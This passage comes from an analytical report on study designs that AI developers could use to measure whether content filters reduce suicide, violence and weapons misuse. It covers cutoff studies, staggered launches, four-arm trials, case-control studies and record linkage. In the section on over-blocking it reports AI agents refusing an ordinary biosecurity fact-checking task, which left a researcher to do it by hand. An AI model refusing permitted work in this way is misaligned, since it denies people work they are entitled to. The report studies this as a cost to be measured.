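In the trial, two people in the filtered group get help through a friend's account and then make an attempt, and four people in the comparison group give up because they have heard about the filter. The trial therefore shows a reduction of 4 attempts, although filtering everyone would prevent 10 per group. A small trial can also overstate the effect of a full launch. This happens if blocking millions of people would lead someone to publish a good workaround but blocking a few thousand would not.

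Other companies' filters make the effect of any one company's filter even harder to detect. Mengesha and colleagues cite a US survey of adults who had used chatbots for health information, in which about 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at least 19% had used both. If OpenAI turned off a filter for a comparison group, some people in that group would still encounter Google's safeguards, and some people in the filtered group would get an answer from Gemini that ChatGPT's filter had blocked.

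A trial that measures violence also has to count attackers rather than victims, but police often never identify the attackers. The victim of a filtered user may be in the comparison group or may never have used a chatbot, so sorting victims by their own chatbot accounts would blur the difference between the groups.

### Filters rarely arrive alone

The simplest study compares harm before and after a developer introduces a filter. But developers usually change several things within a few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October meant to help the model recognise and support people in distress. A researcher trying to isolate the update's effect would have less than two months of earlier data on the same model.

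ChatGPT's user base also grew, from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and 850 million by December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. With six times as many users, deaths among them could rise even if the chatbot had become much safer for each person. Dividing deaths by the number of users accounts for this growth, but people who joined in 2025 may differ from those who joined in 2023 in age, health and reasons for using a chatbot.

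Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growth in use from changes in safety. They estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to about a third. The approach is sensible, but it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot. When the team allowed for uncertainty, they estimated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. They also counted a bad answer as harm, which measures the chatbot's output rather than what happened to the user.

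National figures are also hard to interpret. US suicides fell from 49,476 in 2022 to 48,824 in 2024, a drop of 1.3%. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 600 between two such years, nearly the whole drop. KFF suggests that the national crisis line, wider health benefits and growing distance from the pandemic may have contributed. If a company had launched a content filter in 2023, the decline would be about as much evidence for the filter's effect as for these explanations.

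News coverage can also make a filter's effect hard to isolate. A widely reported death can lead a company to tighten its filter in the same week that it leads users to confide less and doctors and relatives to ask about chatbots. A randomised trial deals with these overlapping causes, but the system being tested may change before the trial ends. The outpatient trial enrolled its first patient in March 2015, and its results appeared in February 2022. A chatbot developer could enrol people in days, but it might replace both the model and the filter during a year of follow-up.

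### Strict filters and high-risk users

Developers apply their strictest filters where they expect the most harm, such as in conversations about suicide, on teenagers' accounts, or on models with dangerous skills. Comparing filtered with unfiltered users therefore makes filters look harmful.

In the dilution example, people who would trigger the filter die at a rate of 200 per 100,000 without it and 180 with it. The rate for all other users is about 13. A researcher who compared the two groups with the filter in place would find blocked users 14 times as likely to die, even though the filter had prevented a tenth of their deaths.

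Medicine has the same problem with treatments for depression. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* reports an average suicide rate of 862 per 100,000 a year in large pooled analyses of antidepressant trials, 66 times the international average. Scaling short trials up to a full year exaggerates the figure. But the drugs can't be the main reason for the high rate, because it includes people who took a placebo, and participants were depressed to begin with.

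Removing high-risk people from the data causes the opposite error. *Decreased suicide rates in recent antidepressant clinical trials* considers whether better screening had kept suicidal patients out of newer trials, which would lower the suicide rate without any improvement in the drugs. Similarly, when a chatbot company bans its most dangerous users, harm per remaining user falls even if the banned users go on to hurt someone, because they are no longer counted as customers.

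Adjusting for known differences, such as age or earlier messages, reduces this bias but can't remove it. A person's determination matters most, and chat logs seldom fully reveal it.

### What gets recorded

Official statistics miss many of the harms that filters are supposed to prevent. The Institute of Medicine cites studies suggesting that official suicide rates are about 30% too low. Some places record a suicide only if there is a note, yet fewer than half of people who die by suicide leave one. Suicide attempts are harder to count because many people who make one never go to hospital. Many assaults are never reported to the police, and someone whose planned attack fails has good reason not to disclose it. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and they list unreported failures among the reasons such harms are hard to track.

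A steady undercount need not distort the estimated percentage change in a harm. If officials record 70% of suicides both before and after a filter is introduced, a 10% fall in the true number appears as a 10% fall in the recorded number. The estimate is distorted when the filter changes the share of cases that officials record.

Some safeguards can prevent harm and also increase the share of the remaining harm that is recorded. In May 2026, OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact, which lets an adult user name a friend or relative whom OpenAI may alert if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. Suppose that without the feature, a group of users would make 100 suicide attempts and hospitals would record half of them. The alerts prevent 10 attempts, but worried friends also take more people to hospital, so hospitals record 60% of the remaining 90. The recorded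 number rises from 50 to 54, so attempts appear to have increased by 8% when they actually fell by 10%.

A developer's own records depend even more on how much effort goes into detection. If a company doubles the number of people who read flagged conversations, it will confirm more users as dangerous, even if the actual number hasn't risen. The Pulitzer Center's account of an overwhelmed OpenAI review team suggests that staffing could limit the count more than users' behaviour does.

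### Attempts, hospital visits and continued planning

Researchers can get around these difficulties by counting a more common event that leads to the final harm. Suicide researchers settled on attempts because studies of deaths often need prohibitively large samples (Jobes and Joiner, 2020). US emergency departments record about 616,000 visits for self-harm a year, nearly 13 for every suicide. At that rate, a trial could detect a 10% reduction in visits with about 820,000 people per group, compared with 10.65 million for a 10% reduction in suicides. The trial would need somewhat more than 820,000 per group to account for people who visit more than once.

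A developer could also count people who return to the same plan after a block, which is more common still and needs no medical records. But the further a measure is from the final harm, the less certain it is that the measure reflects that harm. Colpe and Pringle write in *Data for Building a National Suicide Prevention Strategy* that most people who die by suicide do so on their first attempt, which means many of them would never appear in a count of survivors. *The challenge of suicide prevention* describes a review of 18 trials in which a type of talking therapy reduced repeated self-harm, but too few people had died to show whether it also prevented suicides.

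In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming give two requirements for a substitute outcome. It must be strongly correlated with the final outcome, and the treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's overall effect on the final outcome. Many measures meet only the first requirement, because a treatment can also help or harm people in ways that the substitute does not reflect.

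The best-known failure concerns heart-rhythm drugs. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed such drugs to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, assuming this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. It randomly assigned only patients whose extra beats had already responded to one of the study drugs, so the treatment had worked for all of them by the substitute measure.

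*Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The drugs had controlled the warning sign but made death about two and a half times as likely. This effect was large enough for CAST to detect with only 78 deaths, but the trial would have missed a small benefit or harm.

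Filters could fail in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 people attempt suicide and 5% of them die, which is 50 deaths. The numbers below are invented:

| | Attempts | Share who die | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Filter A | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| Filter B | 900 | 6% | 54 |

Suppose Filter A withholds details that would have made attempts more lethal. It saves ten lives, but a trial that counted attempts would show no effect. Filter B cuts attempts by 10% by discouraging some people, but it causes four extra deaths by pushing others towards something more dangerous.

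Continued planning is a weaker substitute measure than attempts, because the filter acts on the messages that researchers would count. A blocked user who moves to another chatbot appears to the developer to have stopped planning. The outpatient trial shows how measures of this kind can mislead. The risk of self-harm was 29% higher among people offered skills training than among those with usual care (97.5% confidence interval 2% to 64%). Yet more people took part in skills training than in care management, so a developer who tracked engagement would have preferred skills training.

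DeMets and colleagues warn that a substitute outcome validated for one drug may not be valid even for another drug of the same class. Evidence that therapy reduces both suicide attempts and deaths would therefore not justify using attempts to judge a filter, which works differently. Validation requires trials that measure both the substitute and the final outcome, and nobody has run one for a chatbot's filter. Until someone does, a fall in hospital visits is much better evidence than a fall in flagged messages, because hospital records can still include people who switched to another chatbot.

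## Studies an AI developer could run to measure impact

A developer could avoid many of these problems by running several studies with different weaknesses. Current guidance concentrates on robustness, meaning how hard a filter is to bypass. Under AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests and decides whether the evidence is good enough. The examples of evidence are red-team attacks, tests on existing datasets and automated attacks, none of which shows whether fewer people come to harm. Even for robustness, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective.

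Proposals for monitoring AI after release come closer to measuring outcomes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information to collect: how companies build a model into products, how people use those products, and what harm or wider effects follow. The last kind includes sociotechnical field evaluations, which study an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that monitoring could eventually extend to users' health, but warns that different organisations hold the data. Even with those data, a developer would need a comparison group to tell what its filter changed. Each of these seven studies provides a comparison group or supplies a number that the others lack.

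| Study | Comparison | Data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff study | Users whose requests scored just above or just below the blocking threshold | Chat logs and a survey users agree to take | Later harmful requests, help found elsewhere, reported harm |
| Staggered launch | Regions or languages that get a new filter early or late | Official statistics | Assaults, threats, hospital visits |
| Response trial | Blocked users who get different replies by chance | Logs, follow-up questions, health records of those who consent | Use of services, distress, self-harm |
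| Cross-service panel | Blocked panel members who do or don't find the help elsewhere | Records of the services members use | Substitution rate |
| Four-arm trial | No AI, unfiltered model, filtered model, open-weight model | Results on harmless stand-in tasks | Share of people who succeed |
| Case-control study | People involved in known incidents and similar users who were not | Incident records and filter versions | Odds of an incident under each version |
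| Record linkage | Groups with different filters or responses | Health or police records, through a third party | Deaths, hospital treatment, arrests |

### Comparing users near the cutoff

A developer could repeat the Facebook threshold comparison on its own classifier. It would take each user's first request in a given month that scored near the threshold, then follow the users on either side for several weeks. If it used every request, someone who reworded a blocked request until it got through would appear in both groups.

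Human reviewers, rather than the same classifier, should count later harmful requests by grading a random sample of conversations without knowing which users the filter had blocked. The developer would also survey both groups, using the same wording, about whether they had found an answer elsewhere and whether anyone had come to harm. If blocked users are less willing to reply, the results will be biased, so the developer should check for a gap in response rates at the cutoff.

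Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, used a similar threshold to study a law that set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on major platforms. They compared social media use among adolescents just under and just over 16 about three months after the law took effect, and found no clear difference. But more than 85% of the participants under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, so the law had done little to limit their access. The study had only 408 people at follow-up and was designed to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

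A large developer would have far more users near its threshold. It should still check that the share of blocked requests jumps at the threshold before it looks at outcomes. As in the Facebook study, the main weakness is that the result applies only to borderline requests.

The study does not have to withhold protection from anyone, because the developer has already set the threshold. The ethical limit is how far it intrudes on users, since reviewers would read conversations they might otherwise have left alone, and a survey could reach someone in the middle of a crisis. Anyone asked about self-harm should therefore be able to reach a trained person, and nobody should have to answer such questions to keep an account.

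### Launching a filter in stages

A developer with a new filter could turn it on in some regions or languages months before others, then compare the changes in harm. It could measure harm with official statistics, which include victims whether or not they used the chatbot and don't require the developer to identify individual users. Ideally, the developer would choose the order at random. If it started where the problem seemed worst, it would be hard to separate the filter's effect from the differences that led it to choose those places.

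The number of regions limits what the study can show, even if those regions have millions of users. Four regions can be divided into two early and two late in only six ways, so even the best possible result for the early pair would occur by chance one time in six. Eight regions can be divided equally in 70 ways, so a result that extreme would be much stronger evidence.

A developer that launches a filter everywhere at once has no unaffected group to compare against. Australia's social media age limit, which took effect nationwide on 10 December 2025, has the same problem. *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, acknowledges that without such a group, it will be hard to separate the law's effects from normal adolescent development and wider social trends. eSafety plans to compare children who comply with the restrictions with those who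 get around them. That may give useful clues, but the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

The main weakness of launching an AI filter region by region is that chatbots contribute to only a small share of most harms, so regional totals may barely change. People can also get around a regional filter by using an account from elsewhere. Delaying the filter in some regions is easiest to defend ethically when the developer can't launch everywhere at once or doesn't know whether the filter helps. A developer that already has good reason to think a filter prevents serious injury should not delay it just to get a cleaner comparison.

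### Changing the response but not the protection

In a response trial, the filter withholds the dangerous information from everyone, but the developer randomly assigns each user to get a refusal alone, a refusal with a referral, or a safe partial answer. For someone asking about a weapon, a partial answer might explain the law without giving any practical help. For someone in crisis, it could acknowledge what they have said and continue the conversation without discussing methods.

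The developer could compare how many people contact a service, how distressed they are a day later, and how many need hospital treatment for self-harm in the following months. It should count everyone assigned to a reply, including people who close the window immediately. Otherwise, a reply that drives away the most distressed users could appear to work best.

This study may be the most useful one to start with, because a company can assign replies at random in its existing product and quickly adopt the best one. It is also the programme's most direct test of whether a bare refusal harms people in crisis. It can't show how much harm the filter prevents, because the filter stays on for everyone.

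That possibility also limits what the developer can ethically test. A refusal alone is reasonable when someone asks for help with a fraud, but it would be hard to defend for a suicidal user when crisis referrals are already standard. In those conversations, the developer should compare its usual referral with a fuller reply that also includes the referral. An independent committee should review the results as they come in and be able to stop any version that is clearly doing worse.

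### Following people to other services

Researchers could find out how many blocked users get help from another chatbot by paying volunteers for permission to record which services they use. If the filter blocked one request from each of 400 volunteers, and 180 of them got equivalent help elsewhere within a week, the substitution rate would be 0.45. Researchers would have to read the other service's answer before counting someone among the 180, because a person can open another chatbot without getting equivalent help.

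The Australian evaluation shows how hard it is to recruit and keep such a panel. The regulator invited 3,036 parent-child pairs to let software record how the child used their phone. Of these, 940 pairs agreed, but only 318 installed the software, and 127 were still active at the end of May 2026. The software recorded which apps children used and for how long, but not web addresses or messages, so it would miss a chatbot opened in a browser and couldn't show what children asked a chatbot in any app.

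If one member in 1,000 triggered a filter each month, a panel of 127 would produce a blocked request about once every eight months. More practically, researchers could give members a harmless piece of information to find and set the filter to block it. They could vary how long the search takes and how much they pay for success, then measure how often members give up. This would measure substitution among people seeking payment, which may be very different from substitution among people who want to hurt someone.

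People planning violence are unlikely to join such a panel or to behave normally if they do. Participants must know exactly what the researchers can see, including messages from friends who never agreed to take part. Researchers also need to decide beforehand how they will respond to a credible threat. eSafety tells participants that confidentiality has limits when someone is at risk of serious harm. An AI study should do the same, even though this will discourage some of the people it most needs from joining.

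### A four-arm trial with harmless tasks

None of the human trials described earlier compared the same model with and without a separate content filter. A developer could do this by randomly assigning people to four groups and giving them all the same harmless task, chosen because it needs skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one. All four groups would have the internet. With invented results, the trial might look like this:

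| Group | Success rate | Increase over no AI | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | | 1 |
| Unfiltered model | 20% | 15 points | 4 |
| Filtered model | 12% | 7 points | 2.4 |
| Open-weight model | 15% | 10 points | 3 |

The filter seems to cut success by 8 points, from 20% to 12%, which is just over half of what the AI had added. But if the people it blocks download the open-weight model instead, their success rate is 15%, so the filter cuts success by only 5 points, or a third of what the AI had added. A three-arm trial without the open-weight group would have overstated the filter's benefit by 60%.

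Even 5 points may overstate the filter's benefit, because people could use the filtered model for everything it allows and the open-weight model for the rest, and they might do better with both than with either alone. A fifth group with access to both would show whether they do. The developer should also test new open-weight models as they appear, because the filter's benefit would fall to zero if one of them reached 20%. Each test should include a new comparison group, since people recruited a year later may be better at using AI.

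*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three conditions: people without AI, people with AI, and AI working alone. Adding the last condition here would show whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's answer. The paper also proposes measuring uplift as a ratio and gives a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns. That threshold would be too high for judging this filter, because even the unfiltered model in the example raises success only fourfold, yet the difference between success rates of 20% and 15% could matter a great deal if many people attempted the real task.

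The smaller the effect a trial is meant to detect, the more people it needs. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the chosen effect. That would take about 76 people per group to detect an increase from 5% to 25%, and about 1,500 per group to distinguish 20% from 15%. The Active Site laboratory trial had 153 people in total, so to detect the smaller difference, a developer would probably have to use written or computer-based tasks, or measure how far people got as well as whether they finished.

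A developer can't show that a filtered model adds nothing beyond the internet just by failing to find a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Small trials usually fail this test because their results are too imprecise to rule out important differences.

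The real filter would not block a harmless task, so the developer would also have to build a test filter that blocks the stand-in's subject. If the real filter is a classifier trained from written rules, like Anthropic's, the developer should be able to do this by writing new rules for the stand-in and keeping the rest of the training the same. The test filter must have about the same recall and false-positive rate as the real one. Otherwise the trial would measure the effect of a different filter from the one users encounter.

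The main weakness is that success at the safe stand-in task may not predict success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on one safe task predict results on similar safe tasks, with a minimum R² of 0.25 as an example. This threshold is low because it allows up to three-quarters of the variation to go unexplained. Even if a safe task passes this check, nobody can test whether its results predict success in a real attack.

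The trial is easier to defend ethically than most, since participants consent and nobody makes anything dangerous. But participants may learn skills that carry over to harmful work, so researchers should screen them and supervise any use of an unfiltered model. Money need not be a serious obstacle. The METR author thinks people who can run such a complicated operation are harder to find than funding, and suggests that AI companies pool money or that government safety institutes run the trials.

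### Working backwards from incidents

When harm is rare, it can be more efficient to start with the people it happened to. In a case-control study, the cases might be chatbot users who attacked someone or attempted suicide. The controls would be users of similar age with similar flagged conversations who had no known incident. Researchers would look up which version of the filter each person had when they first asked for help, then calculate:

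**odds ratio = (cases with stricter filter ÷ cases with looser filter) ÷ (controls with stricter filter ÷ controls with looser filter)**

Suppose 20 of 60 cases had the stricter filter, compared with 120 of 240 controls. The odds ratio is (20 ÷ 40) ÷ (120 ÷ 120), or 0.5. If the groups were otherwise alike, the stricter filter would have halved the odds of an incident.

The study should compare users by filter version rather than by whether the filter blocked them, because blocked users are at higher risk to begin with. Both versions also need to be in use at the same time, as in a staggered launch or a randomised trial. The case-control method greatly reduces the private data needed. In this example, researchers would look up 300 people instead of matching millions of accounts to official records.

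The result depends on how researchers find the cases. Lists from coroners, hospitals or police would be less selective than news reports. Researchers could also mistake which version someone had if that person had more than one account, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

People who have died cannot consent, and their families may not want strangers to read their last conversations. Where possible, researchers should use only the filter version and a few basic facts, and ask the family before reading any messages. In a criminal case, they may also have to wait until the trial is over.

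### Linking accounts to official records

Surveys miss people who have died and many who are seriously ill. Linkage to health records can include them without giving the developer anyone's medical history:

1. Users decide whether to join and give their name and date of birth on a separate form.
2. The developer randomly assigns those who join to different filters or responses.
3. A trusted third party receives the names and dates of birth with a study number for each person, but no conversations.
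4. The third party finds the matching health records and removes the names.
5. Independent researchers compare the groups on a secure system. The developer receives only totals.

Australia's evaluation uses a similar separation. A survey contractor holds the identifying details, a government research institute handles the linkage, and the regulator joins the resulting files using study numbers. The arrangement protects privacy well, but few people took part in the linkage. Of the 3,036 eligible pairs, 443 completed the steps for linking school test results and 283 (about 9%) did so for health records. More had been interested, but many never returned an extra form sent by email. A developer could probably raise participation by putting the whole process in one place.

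At a 9% consent rate, a developer could not feasibly measure an effect on suicides. The high-risk comparison in the previous section needed 745,000 people per group to detect a 10% reduction, so the developer would have to invite about eight million per group. If hospital visits for self-harm are about 13 times as common as suicides among high-risk users, as they are nationally, detecting a 10% reduction in those visits would take fewer than 60,000 people per group, or a little over 600,000 invitations per group. A leading chatbot company might be able to run a study of that size.

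The main weakness is that people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Someone planning an assault, for example, is unlikely to let researchers see their police record. Because participants are randomly assigned after they consent, the comparison is still fair among them, but the effect may differ for everyone else. Police records also include only the offenders police identify.

For ethical reasons, the study must never send information about participants back to the organizations that supply its data. Nobody should join if police could use the study to find out who had confessed violent thoughts to a chatbot, or if the company could use it to close a patient's account. Emergency disclosures need their own rules, separate from the research.

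### Counting the harm from over-blocking

A study can count the harm a filter prevents and the harm it causes if researchers measure the same outcome in everyone assigned to each group. Here is an invented example in which 200,000 users with borderline requests are divided equally between a looser filter and a stricter one:

| Users | People in each group | Suicide attempts, looser filter | Suicide attempts, stricter filter |
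|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for details of a method | 2,000 | 40 | 30 |
| Other flagged users | 98,000 | 98 | 108 |
| Total | 100,000 | 138 | 138 |

A developer who tracked only the users in the first row would conclude that the stricter filter cut attempts by a quarter. Across all users, it prevented ten attempts and caused ten others, so the total did not change. Researchers can measure this net effect without knowing which users belong in which row, because the total reflects both changes.

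Many harms of over-blocking aren't injuries. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes asking AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand. In a company's logs, this might look like an automated system sending many requests about dangerous biology. The company would need to follow up with the user to learn that the filter had wasted a researcher's time and perhaps left errors in a paper about safety.

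Researchers should therefore use the survey in the cutoff study to ask what people were trying to do and what happened when they couldn't, such as whether they lost a day's work, put off seeing a doctor, or left a software flaw unfixed. In the four-arm trial, each participant could also attempt a legitimate task in a related subject. If the filter reduced success at the stand-in task by 8 points but at the legitimate task by 12, the developer would know that it was mostly obstructing useful work. Researchers should report injuries and lost work separately, because combining them requires deciding how many hours of research are worth one injury.

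### Matching the study to the harm

| Harm | Most suitable studies | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Response trial with linked health records, supported by the cutoff study | Distress, use of services, hospital treatment |
| Violence between individuals | Case-control study within a staggered launch, with police or coroners' records | Recorded attacks and serious threats |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Four-arm trial combined with a risk model | Success at stand-in tasks and estimated risk |

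Self-harm is the easiest type of harm to study directly because the person asking is usually the person at risk, hospitals record many of the outcomes, and different replies may affect that person differently. A developer could measure distress within weeks and hospital treatment within a year or two.

The effect on violence is harder to measure because the victim may never have used the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot plays a part in 1% of assaults in a region and a new filter prevents a tenth of those. Total assaults would fall by 0.1%, which no staggered launch could detect. A case-control study limited to incidents in which investigators found relevant conversations has a better chance of detecting an effect. The panel could show where people go after being blocked, but it probably wouldn't capture those intending serious violence.

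For mass-casualty weapons, only trials and models are feasible, because there are no incidents to use as cases and nobody should give a real suspect an unfiltered AI system as an experiment. The trial would replace some of the guesses in the uplift model from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* with measurements, but the number of attackers would remain a guess. AISI recommends that developers keep monitoring risk after release, for example by paying people to report new jailbreaks.

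### Plans, null results and outside researchers

A developer with seven studies and dozens of outcomes could easily find something encouraging to report. If a useless filter is tested on 20 independent outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Before seeing any results, the developer should therefore register a plan that specifies the filter version, the comparison, the main outcome, the length of follow-up and the smallest effect worth detecting.

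Barnes and colleagues registered their Australian study in a clinical trials registry, and the Australian regulator's team published a protocol for its study, *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*. But a public plan for a biology trial might reveal too much about dangerous tasks or weak points in a filter. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI safety institutes hold such plans in a restricted registry and review the methods before data collection begins. Researchers could still publish the registration date and a general description of the main outcome.

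Results that show no effect or show harm also need to be published. eSafety, the Australian regulator, has agreements with universities that let their researchers publish whatever they find. It may check a manuscript for factual errors and confidential information, but it can't stop publication. AI companies could agree to the same terms. The Australian evaluation isn't fully independent, because eSafety funds and leads it and also enforces the rules being evaluated, but a separate government review will also examine the law.

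The first results suggest that the regulator is willing to publish disappointing figures. eSafety's *Early insights from eSafety's comprehensive evaluation project* reports that the share of under-16s with a social media account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, a relative drop of about 20%. The share using social media at all fell by only 5%, from 85.9% to 81.5%. A platform that counted closed accounts would therefore have reported much more progress than one that asked children whether they still used social media. The regulator considers it too early to judge effects on wellbeing, and without a comparison group, we can't be confident that the law caused even these falls.

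Outside researchers need enough data to repeat the company's analysis and try a different one. Voluntary access is unreliable. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed a widely used research tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to give researchers some access. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which brings it under these rules from January 2027.

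Under the process described in the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), researchers at a recognised institution apply to a national regulator for access to data that is not public. They must be independent of commercial interests and make their results available free of charge. The regulator normally decides within 80 working days whether to send the company a formal request, and can require researchers to work on a secure system that the data never leave. Researchers may study whether a company's measures against risks to public health, minors or mental well-being are effective. Those measures would seem to include content filters.

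It is unclear how much this will help. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and that it is unsettled whether ordinary chats are covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess. Conversations about suicide or violence often involve no web search, so researchers' ability to study the filters that matter most here depends on whether the designation covers ordinary chats.

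Access has also been slow. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and that none had yet received data. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe the rejection of their own request. Even researchers who gain legal access to a company's records can't get results from a randomised comparison that the company never ran. Developers who want outsiders to check their filters should keep a record of which users had which version and when.

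### Privacy, liability and withheld protection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a researcher, and a dataset that joins those conversations to medical records would be extremely damaging if it leaked. Keeping names, conversations and outcomes separate reduces that risk but can't remove it. A developer should therefore begin with studies that need less private information, such as the four-arm trial, and link records only when no other source can answer the question. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that a formal privacy assessment is likely to be mandatory when a very large service identifies systemic risks.

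Another reason for companies to hesitate is that a study showing that a filter failed, or that refusals increased self-harm, could become evidence in a lawsuit. But avoiding such studies doesn't protect users, and families are already suing without them. Lawmakers could limit how courts use research that follows a registered plan, while leaving victims free to use all other evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes reporting systems in other fields, some of which accept confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. Confidentiality makes sense for a report about one patient or user, but the overall result of a trial should be public, because otherwise people would hear only about the filters that worked.

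The most serious objection to these studies is that a comparison group goes without protection. This rules out some studies, because no developer should randomly give users instructions for a weapon or a suicide method, or give children a looser filter for the sake of research. Most of the designs in this section don't require either. The response trial blocks dangerous details for everyone, the four-arm trial uses harmless tasks, and the cutoff study follows decisions that the filter would have made anyway.

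The objection to testing a looser filter on borderline requests assumes that the stricter filter is safer, which is what the study is meant to find out. Doctors made a similar assumption about the heart-rhythm drugs tested in the CAST trial, but patients given a placebo were less likely to die. Developers already loosen and tighten filters for millions of people at once, with no comparison group and no committee watching for harm. Changing the filter for a random half of those users first would expose fewer people to a mistake and give the developer a chance to notice it.
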